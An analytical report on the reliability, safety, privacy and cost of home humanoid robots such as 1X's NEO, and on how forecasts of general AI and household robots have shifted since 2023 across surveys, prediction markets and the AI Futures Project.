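chance of completing everything = *p*^*n*

Figure's Helix 2.5 had an overall success rate of 56% in unseen homes. At that rate, a robot would complete all five chores on a list only about 6% of the time. The formula also applies to the steps within a chore, so a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step chore about 61% of the time.

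A robot's results on different chores in the same home often aren't independent, because poor lighting or a cramped kitchen can make every chore harder. Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of chores in half of all homes and only 22% in the other half. Its average is still 56%, but its chance of completing five chores rises from 6% to about 30%, because it does well in the easy homes. It would complete all five on 59% of days in an easy home but almost never in a difficult one, so a buyer can't use the average success rate to predict how well a robot will work in their home.

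One failure can also cause another. If the robot leaves wet clothes in the washing machine, it will have nothing dry to fold. If it breaks a glass, someone may have to sweep the floor before the robot can go back into the kitchen.

The biggest improvement may come from noticing mistakes and correcting them. Take the 50-step chore again, and suppose the robot can notice and undo a share *r* of its mistakes, then try the step once more. Its chance of getting through each step becomes:

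chance per step = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *p*

With *p* at 99%, a robot that can recover from half its mistakes finishes the chore about 78% of the time. If it can recover from 90% of them, it finishes about 95% of the time, although it makes just as many mistakes on the first try. A robot can recover from dropping a sock but not from dropping a wine glass, so it should be much more careful with fragile things.

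A remote worker can also provide this kind of recovery, but that gets expensive. At 99% per step, the robot makes one mistake every two chores on average. With five chores a day in each of 10,000 homes, the robots would need help 25,000 times a day. If each call took five minutes, the calls would fill about 260 eight-hour shifts a day. Expert Mode, as 1X describes it, doesn't provide help on demand. Owners have to schedule sessions in advance, so a robot that gets stuck while everyone is at work may stay stuck until somebody comes home.

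Factories avoid many of these problems by changing the surroundings to suit the robot. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News. But it repeated the same job, and BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Few families would modify their homes this way, and a home robot has to deal with a less predictable mix of objects, including toys, phones and pets.

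### Injury, breakage and repair

Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs and hot appliances among the things a home robot has to cope with every day. NEO's design reduces some of the danger. The robot weighs only 66 pounds and has a soft body and covered joints that can't pinch fingers. 1X also lists a head injury criterion below 250 for it. The criterion combines how sharply a head accelerates in an impact with how long the acceleration lasts. American crash-test rules for cars allow up to 700 for an adult and 390 for a one-year-old, so 250 is fairly reassuring, but 1X doesn't describe the impact it tested.

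NEO could do more harm by falling on someone than by walking into them. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 meters per second, it has about 29 joules of kinetic energy. If it fell over from standing, its center of mass would drop roughly 0.8 meters and release about 235 joules, eight times as much. In an early press trial, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it. Switching off a robot vacuum makes it safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. This is a good reason to put home robots on wheels, although wheels don't help much on stairs.

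Broken dishes are a less serious but probably more common problem. NEO's newer hands can sense touch, control their grip and resist water, but a robot with good touch sensors can still put a glass down half off the edge of a table. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that this hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

There is very little evidence from people who have lived with a humanoid robot for long. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with one for a year. Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, reports that the robot wrecked her dishes and weighed 60 kilograms in its transport case, and that no company would insure it. Hers is a single case and may not apply to NEO, which is designed for homes, but the question of insurance applies to any robot that can damage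 property or injure people.

Repairs could also become a regular expense. 1X rates NEO's tendon drives, which pull on cords to move its joints, for 2 million cycles at normal load. A joint that moved once every five seconds for four hours a day would reach that limit in a little under two years. At three times the normal load, the rating drops to 100,000 cycles. 1X lists a one-day service to replace the drives, but under its preorder terms, customers don't get the warranty details until they are invited to buy.

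### Privacy

Remote help sometimes lets a stranger look around the home. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that this doesn't hide the letters on the table. 1X also lets owners mark rooms that NEO must not enter, such as the bathroom, though it then can't clean them.

Owners can refuse to let 1X use their data to improve its robots, but NEO still sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers while it works alone. 1X says it does not store this data. Bernt Børnich, who runs the company, describes early ownership as a kind of social contract in which customers provide data and the robot gets better. That description seems fair, but visitors and children haven't agreed to the exchange.

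Such images have leaked before. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba vacuum photographed the homes of people who had agreed to help train its software. Contract workers in Venezuela labeled the pictures, and some of them shared photos, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private social media groups. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, and the labeling company said the sharing broke their contracts. 1X says its experts are its own employees, which may make a similar leak less likely. But NEO also has arms, so anyone who broke into an owner's account might be able to move things in the home as well as watch it.

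### The cost of an hour saved

NEO's $499 monthly subscription has a six-month minimum, so renting the robot costs at least $2,994, according to Merritt (2026) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Buying it becomes cheaper than renting after 40 months, if it lasts that long without expensive repairs.

Whether that is good value depends on how much work the robot takes off people's hands, which is not the same as how many hours it runs:

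cost per hour saved = monthly cost ÷ (hours of housework completed − hours spent helping the robot)

Suppose a household gives a rented robot two chores a day, or 60 a month, and each would take a person half an hour. Someone spends five minutes per chore preparing the room and checking the result. The table shows the cost of each hour saved at two success rates, and what happens if the robot needs 15 minutes of attention per chore instead.

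| Chores completed | Attention per chore | Hours saved per month | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 5 minutes | 11.8 | $42 |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 23.5 | $21 |
| 56% | 15 minutes | 1.8 | $277 |
| 95% | 15 minutes | 13.5 | $37 |

These numbers leave out breakages, any extra work a failed attempt creates, and time spent supervising the robot. A robot that someone has to watch for the whole chore saves time only if that person can do something else at the same time.

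Speed matters less if the robot can work alone. If NEO took 3.4 times as long as a person, two half-hour chores would take it about 3.4 hours, which is within the four hours 1X gives for a full battery. A family that is out all day might not mind the wait, but they would have to trust the robot alone with their dishes and dog. If someone had to watch it, a slower robot would take up more of that person's time.

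## How forecasts of general AI have moved since 2023

Most forecasts of when general AI will arrive have moved earlier since 2023, but some have hardly changed and others have moved in both directions. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. On Metaculus, one forecast has barely changed since the spring of 2023, and another has moved about two years later. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts to later dates in 2025, then to much earlier ones in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, has a date more than 20 years after the AI Futures Project's.

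These groups are forecasting different events, so their dates can't be combined into one trend. For example, the difference between a survey answer from 2023 and a Metaculus date from 2026 would not reflect a change in anyone's opinion.

| Source | Event | Who answers | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Published AI researchers | 2042 (answers from December 2024) |
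| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and game-playing | Anyone who signs up | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus, stricter question | One system passes harder tests and can assemble a model car | Anyone who signs up | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Invited experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
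| AI Futures Project | AI can replace all of an AI company's human researchers | Six authors | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down (November 2026) |

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the first three rounds used nearly identical questions, which makes the answers easier to compare. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* calls this a very high bar because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption and estimate when such machines will be feasible, not when people will use them.

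AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation.

| Answers collected | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The latest come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. In the 2016 round, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061. That date had barely moved by 2022, then came forward 13 years in the 2023 round. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

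An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore never be later than the date for all tasks, but in the latest round it was 56 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong, explains that some participants got one question and some the other, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of typical tasks, while "every occupation" makes them look for the hardest case, such as a judge or a nurse. Both dates have moved earlier in every round since 2022, so the direction of the change is much better evidence than either date.

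AI Impacts calculates the survey's 50% date by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. This is not the same as taking the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three researchers give the event chances of 95%, 45% and 10% by 2042. The average is 50%, so 2042 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think the event will probably come later.

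For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The answers also date from December 2024, when the first reasoning models had been out for three months, so the 2042 date reflects almost nothing that happened in 2025 and 2026.

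### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and each lists tests that a single system must pass. The weaker question requires the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person through typed conversation. The system must also score 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret, match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all the rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

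Metaculus's stricter question on general AI requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. It must also score highly on a wide range of exam questions and on a set of programming problems. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, so the forecast date depends partly on when robots can do skilled manual work.

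The robotic condition requires only one successful assembly, so meeting it would be more like filming a robot doing a chore once than showing that it can do housework reliably. But the chance of meeting every condition by a given year can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. If forecasters thought the other tests were 80% likely to be passed by 2030 and assembling the car was 40% likely, they could give the whole question at most a 40% chance.

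The forecast date for the stricter question moved sharply earlier around the start of 2023 and has stayed in a narrow range since. Max Roser's *AI timelines* (2023), a review for Our World in Data, gave it as 2040. By that spring, soon after GPT-4 came out, it was about 2032. Todd's 2025 review of forecasts put it at 2031 as of December 2024. In Metaculus's question list of July 26, 2026, it was October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. That was about six years away, compared with about nine in the spring of 2023.

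The date for the weaker question moved from about 2026 in the spring of 2023 to August 2028 in July 2026, even though AI systems became far more capable over those three years. Part of the reason is that time passed without the event happening. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened yet, their 50% date will be about three years away in both 2023 and 2026, although they haven't changed their mind. The choice of tests may matter too. AI companies have little reason to prove that a new model can learn a 1984 Atari game under Metaculus's conditions, so the question could stay open for years after a system is good enough to pass.

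### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May 2026. The median expert's date for general AI is 2050, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, give 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance, so the chance of general AI by 2050 is closer to 40% than to 50%.

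Under this panel's question, general AI arrives only when AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and most of the panel agrees that this has happened. AI Impacts' definition also includes physical work, so it describes a harder event, yet its date is eight years earlier. The definitions therefore can't explain the difference, and the condition about 2100 makes it even more puzzling. The most likely explanation is that the two groups contain different people, or that the institute's questions lead people to answer more cautiously.

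The experts on the panel also disagree with one another. In 2025 they estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. The American magazine Mother Jones reported that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, one of those problems. If the proof holds up, the second group's estimate was much too low.

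### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones. An automated coder would be so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher would make the company's human researchers obsolete. A top-expert-dominating AI would match the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

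In *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. By then, the team's own medians, the dates by which they gave this a 50% chance, were later than 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of roughly 2027 when they began writing in early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had moved to 2028 by publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A forecaster's most likely year can come before their median. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2028.

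In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model, and its dates for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The new model starts with METR's time horizon and extends the trend until it reaches the length of task that an automated coder would need to handle. It then adjusts the trend for three effects:

- Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would make each doubling take longer.
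- AI may speed up AI research, which would make each doubling shorter.
- Long tasks may get easier to master as the horizon grows. The group argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards.

The second stage of the model covers research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third stage begins once AI can do all the research. AI can then keep speeding up its own progress without more chips only if its research taste improves fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

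According to the AI Futures Project, most of the move to later dates came from better modelling, not from news about AI. The old model overestimated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. With median settings, it gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, while the new one gave 2032. Kokotajlo also said the world was moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario, in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

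Tom Davidson's model of AI progress gave a date of 2040 for general AI when he built it. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians for an automated coder earlier twice.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
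| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's revised tests showed a faster trend, and new models kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

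Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Reaching three working years, at 2,000 hours a year, would take about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace of about 5.5 months per doubling. Reaching one working year would take about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new pace of about 4 months per doubling. In this rough projection, the lower threshold and faster pace together bring the date forward by about two years. One of the two changes is based on one forecaster's impression of a single model.

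Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate the date, one from the revenue of the leading AI company and one from uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. They assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

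Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts an automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take about 15 months, which moves the date to November 2027. METR and Redwood Research had both questioned surveys of this kind.

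Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on uplift, revenue and the time horizon gave nearly the same date, but he chose the settings for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, and admits they may still have leaned towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence. The ranges also differ far more than the medians. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

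### The November 2026 revision

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the six forecasters revised their dates again. All six now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Earlier, Lifland's median had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029. The six also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

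METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group then estimated the date in six ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
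|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
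| Keep only those runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method matters because it doesn't assume further acceleration. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI's research taste reaches the level of the best human researchers in the second half of 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results on research taste from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with answers that can be checked. Doing well on those tasks is a different skill from choosing a research programme whose value won't be clear for a year.

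The last method gives the earliest date. The full model simulates many possible futures with different settings, and the group discarded every run without a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right, but very few runs had produced such a speed-up, so the February date depends on unusual combinations of settings. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the runs the group had kept. Lifland and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion about why their model had been so wrong.

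Most of the six methods use Anthropic's data or METR's account of it, so their forecasts aren't independent, and one mistake in the data or the account would shift several dates at once. METR's estimate had a wide range, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it.

OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace at which its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. This is a more direct objection to the forecast, but it doesn't refute it, because the forecast needs only one company to build a superhuman AI researcher. Still, many of OpenAI's employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's pace, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect. Its result makes it more likely that something else caused part of Anthropic's speed-up.

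Other sceptics point out that recent progress has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. They also doubt that better AI researchers would be enough to start a runaway process. The first objection applies most to the straight-line method, which assumes that the recent pace will last.

Zvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

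His disagreement with the six authors may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 80% if the 1.7 figure is right and 15% if it is wrong. Such a researcher is then more likely than not in 2027 only if the figure is at least 54% likely to be right. Because so much of the evidence is secret, a careful reader could easily put that likelihood above or below 54%.

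The assumption about slowdowns matters just as much. If the chance is 60% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely, the overall chance is 45%. Before August 2026, the group's published notes implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the authors had been assuming they did not. Clearing up this inconsistency may account for a small part of the change during 2026.

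### Why some dates moved later while others moved earlier

Two groups can move their forecasts in opposite directions without disagreeing about any evidence. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey moved their forecasts earlier after seeing systems such as ChatGPT. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later, mainly because it fixed its model. On Metaculus, forecasters on the question about a weaker form of general AI had to rule out dates that had already passed.

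How often a group updates its forecasts also affects how much change its record shows. AI Impacts waited 21 months to publish its latest answers. Over roughly the same period, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast several years later and then several years earlier. A survey of those forecasters at only the start and end of the period would have recorded one modest change and missed the reversal.

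The size of a group also affects how quickly its forecast moves. If one member of a panel of a thousand moves their date by ten years, the panel's median hardly changes. The AI Futures Project has a handful of forecasters who work together and read the same reports, so one strong piece of evidence can move them all within a week, but they can also all make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project believes most experts have not thought much about when general AI will arrive, so a large survey may mostly record general impressions.

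People inside AI companies tend to expect faster progress. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI were giving dates such as 2027 and 2028. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect their technology to soon become far more powerful.

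The form of the question can change the answer, even with the same people and the same definition. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. Both questions are about the same beliefs, so the answers should match. But people who name 2045 as their 50% year might give only 30% if asked for the chance by 2045. The AI Futures Project describes this effect in the 2023 survey as huge. It is a good reason to be suspicious of small differences between forecasts from different surveys.

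### How short-range forecasts turned out

Many forecasts of AI benchmark scores can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2042. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts to predict results on three AI benchmarks and the date when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's 2025 review, superforecasters had given the outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected a gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

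In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model by itself. By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so AI had almost certainly reached this milestone early.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. On this measure, progress that took 12 months instead of the predicted 8 would have a pace of about 67%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

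The 65% figure depends on how they combined the results. When they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category, the average was 75% and the median 84%, though they considered this a worse method. By July 2026, newer data had raised their main estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. For the August figure they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set. They graded their own predictions, but they published both the predictions and the method.

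The scenario's predictions about politics and public opinion were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together in a single project by mid-2026, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this. The largest numerical error was in how important the American public would consider AI. The survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect they picked the wrong one.

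## What experts forecast for household robots

Forecasts of household robots have moved in both directions since 2023. During 2025, bettors lowered their estimate of the chance that a reliable, general household robot would exist before 2030 from 67% to 49%. Between October 2025 and July 2026, another group of forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that a general-purpose robot would cost less than $20,000 before 2030 from 42% to 74%. The two changes are compatible because a robot could be sold at that price without being reliable.

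There are also far fewer forecasts about household robots than about general AI. About 1,900 people have answered the stricter Metaculus question about general AI, but some questions about household robots have fewer than 25 forecasters.

### What 65 experts expected in 2020 and 2021

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to quantify the automation of unpaid housework. It reports a survey of 65 AI experts from universities, corporate research and business in the UK and Japan about 17 household tasks. The study came out in February 2023, but the experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, before ChatGPT and the robot policies that learn from web data.

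The study used the Delphi method, in which people make forecasts separately, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. Interviews with ten of the experts settled the list of tasks. Each expert then estimated the percentage of people's time on each task that AI could take over in five years, and in ten. The experts with the highest and lowest answers explained them in writing. After everyone had seen these explanations and a summary of the answers, 57 of the 65 experts changed at least one estimate. They still disagreed widely, and the standard deviation of the ten-year estimates fell only from 28 to 24 percentage points.

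On average, the experts expected AI to be able to automate 27% of the time spent on a household task within five years and 39% within ten. The ten-year average was 44% for housework and 28% for care work.

| Task | Share of time in five years | Share of time in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping (highest) | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
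| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Gardening | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare (lowest) | 12% | 21% |

The overall figure of 39% covers more than robots. Lehdonvirta and colleagues told the experts to count any use of AI, so an app that reorders groceries would qualify. The three tasks with the highest five-year estimates were grocery shopping, other shopping and using services, all of which mostly need software. The average also gives every task the same weight, so mending clothes counts as much as cooking. The five physical chores in the table, from cleaning to laundry, average 32% in five years and 45% in ten.

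The experts predicted a slowdown on this measure, with a gain of 27 percentage points in the first five years and 12 more in the next five. Part of the early gain may have come from machines that already existed in 2020, such as robot vacuums, because the experts were asked to estimate how much time AI could save, not how much new technology would add.

British experts estimated 32% for five years and 42% for ten, while Japanese experts estimated 24% and 36%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues say in their discussion that the British ten-year estimates were 33% higher, but that is the five-year gap, and the ten-year gap is about 17%.

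Most of the difference between the countries came from men. Women's ten-year forecasts averaged about 38% in both countries, while men's averaged 46% in the UK and 35% in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men saw little demand for such machines because they do so little housework. In Japan, working-age men spend 18% as much time on domestic work as women, compared with 56% in the UK. This explanation is tentative because the experts were not a random sample and each of the four groups was small.

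The instructions were to consider only what would be technically possible, but many experts found it hard to ignore demand. When they explained why machines would not take over childcare, they wrote more about whether parents would accept it than about what machines could do. The estimates therefore combine forecasts about technology with forecasts about what people will want.

Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between countries or sexes. Averaged over all the tasks, the most pessimistic expert expected AI to save 9% of the time within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72%. By profession, the average was 35% for experts in corporate research and start-ups, 40% for academics and 42% for people in business. The first group may have given lower forecasts because they had the most practical experience of building such systems and knew more about what goes wrong.

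### How the five-year estimates turned out

The five-year estimates reached their target dates between September 2025 and June 2026. The experts were estimating how much of a person's time the best available machine could save, not how many families would own one, so slow deliveries of home robots aren't evidence against the estimates.

The experts' forecast for cooking looks the most clearly wrong. On average, they forecast the automation of 32% of cooking time, but Rivière and Denain still rated cooking as early research in February 2026. The forecast is more plausible if it includes kitchen appliances with some AI, which the broad definition allowed.

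The estimate for household cleaning, 34%, is easier to defend. Robot vacuums can do much of the floor cleaning, and companies have started to offer help with other cleaning. Live Science's *Have your say* reports that the startup Tau Robotics hires out robots in San Francisco to vacuum, wipe counters and take out the trash, and mentions a price of $30 an hour for robot cleaners. But the existence of such a service doesn't show how much of the work the robots do without human help.

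Ironing and folding, at 31%, are uncertain. Weave's robot folds common clothes with remote help, and 1X has shown its NEO robot ironing a shirt. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but for these chores slowness matters less than failures that someone has to fix.

These verdicts are tentative because nobody has measured how much time such machines save across ordinary homes. The ten-year estimates are for dates between September 2030 and June 2031, and comparing time diaries from homes with and without robots would test them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked experts only once, so their study gives a baseline for 2020–21 but can't show whether expectations have changed since.

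### Folding laundry as well as a professional

Surveys of AI researchers have also covered individual physical tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, 21% of those invited. They estimated when AI would match or beat human experts or professionals at 32 tasks, including folding laundry. A random group of at least 24 researchers considered each task.

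Some later figures rest on far fewer answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, includes only three people's forecasts for folding laundry, in an appendix table. They gave AI a 50% chance of doing it within 2, 5 and 10 years, respectively. For a 90% chance, one said 3 years and the other two said 15. Counting from 2019, the median dates are 2024 for a 50% chance and 2034 for 90%. If the person who said 5 years had said 9, the median date for a 50% chance would have been 2028.

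It isn't clear that any robot has reached this milestone yet. Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded 99.1% of garments successfully, but the company ran the test itself. DYNA's napkin-folding robot worked at about 60% of human speed. If speed counts, a robot can fold neatly most of the time and still fall short of a professional.

Forecasts given as a number of years can be misleading when you compare surveys, because the years are counted from the date of each survey. If researchers say in 2019 that laundry folding is five years away, and in 2023 that it is three years away, the wait has become shorter, but the expected date has moved from 2024 to 2026.

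You can't tell from the 2016 and 2019 answers whether the forecast date for laundry has changed since 2023. You can't infer it from the AI Impacts dates for machines doing every task either, because those dates depend on tasks much harder than folding clothes.

Laundry may also be a poor guide to other housework. According to the IEEE Spectrum article that proposed the Robot Olympics, basic folding happens to suit current techniques very well, but general-purpose robots will probably need new ones. If so, robots could meet the laundry milestone years before they can clean a kitchen.

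### A bet on a reliable robot before 2030

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, a price of 60% means that traders can bet as if the event had a 60% chance. Its question *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030 has unusually detailed resolution criteria. The robot has to:

- find its way around a variety of homes, including homes with more than one level, and handle fragile objects safely
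- do at least five of six kinds of chore, which are cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care
- adapt to the household's routines and instructions
- do the work at least as well as most people, taking no more than five times as long
- need human help to fix a failure in no more than 5% of chores

Independent reviews, testimonials or good case studies from real homes must support the claim. The robot doesn't have to be cheap or even on general sale, so the question is about reliability, the second of the four milestones for household robots. The person who wrote the question will judge whether a robot meets the criteria.

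Current robots are far from meeting this standard. Figure's Helix 2.5 failed 44% of the time on only three chores, almost nine times the permitted rate. A robot may leave out only one kind of chore, so it must be able to cook or look after a pet. The speed requirement would also rule out some robots, since Epoch AI says they take 3 to 10 times as long as people.

Traders in the market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* became less confident during 2025. Saved prices were 67% in January, 52% in July, 53% in November and 49% at the end of the year, when the market had about 640 traders.

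Some of this fall was simply time running out. If the robot has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, and *n* years remain, its chance of arriving before the deadline is:

chance before the deadline = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

In January 2025, with five years left, the price was 67%, which implies a chance of about 20% a year if the chance is the same every year. At that rate, the price would have been 59% with four years left. In December it was 49%, which implies about 15.5% a year. So the price fell 8 points because less time was left and another 10 because traders had become more pessimistic. On the same assumption, the date by which traders saw a 50% chance moved back about two years in eleven months, from early 2028 to early 2030.

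One trader said the price had not risen because "timelines have extended in general". In 2025 the AI Futures Project also pushed back its dates for automated coding, so traders may have been reacting to expectations about AI as a whole rather than to news about robots. Traders argued over a film that Figure released with its Figure 03 robot in October, but the price in November was almost the same as in July.

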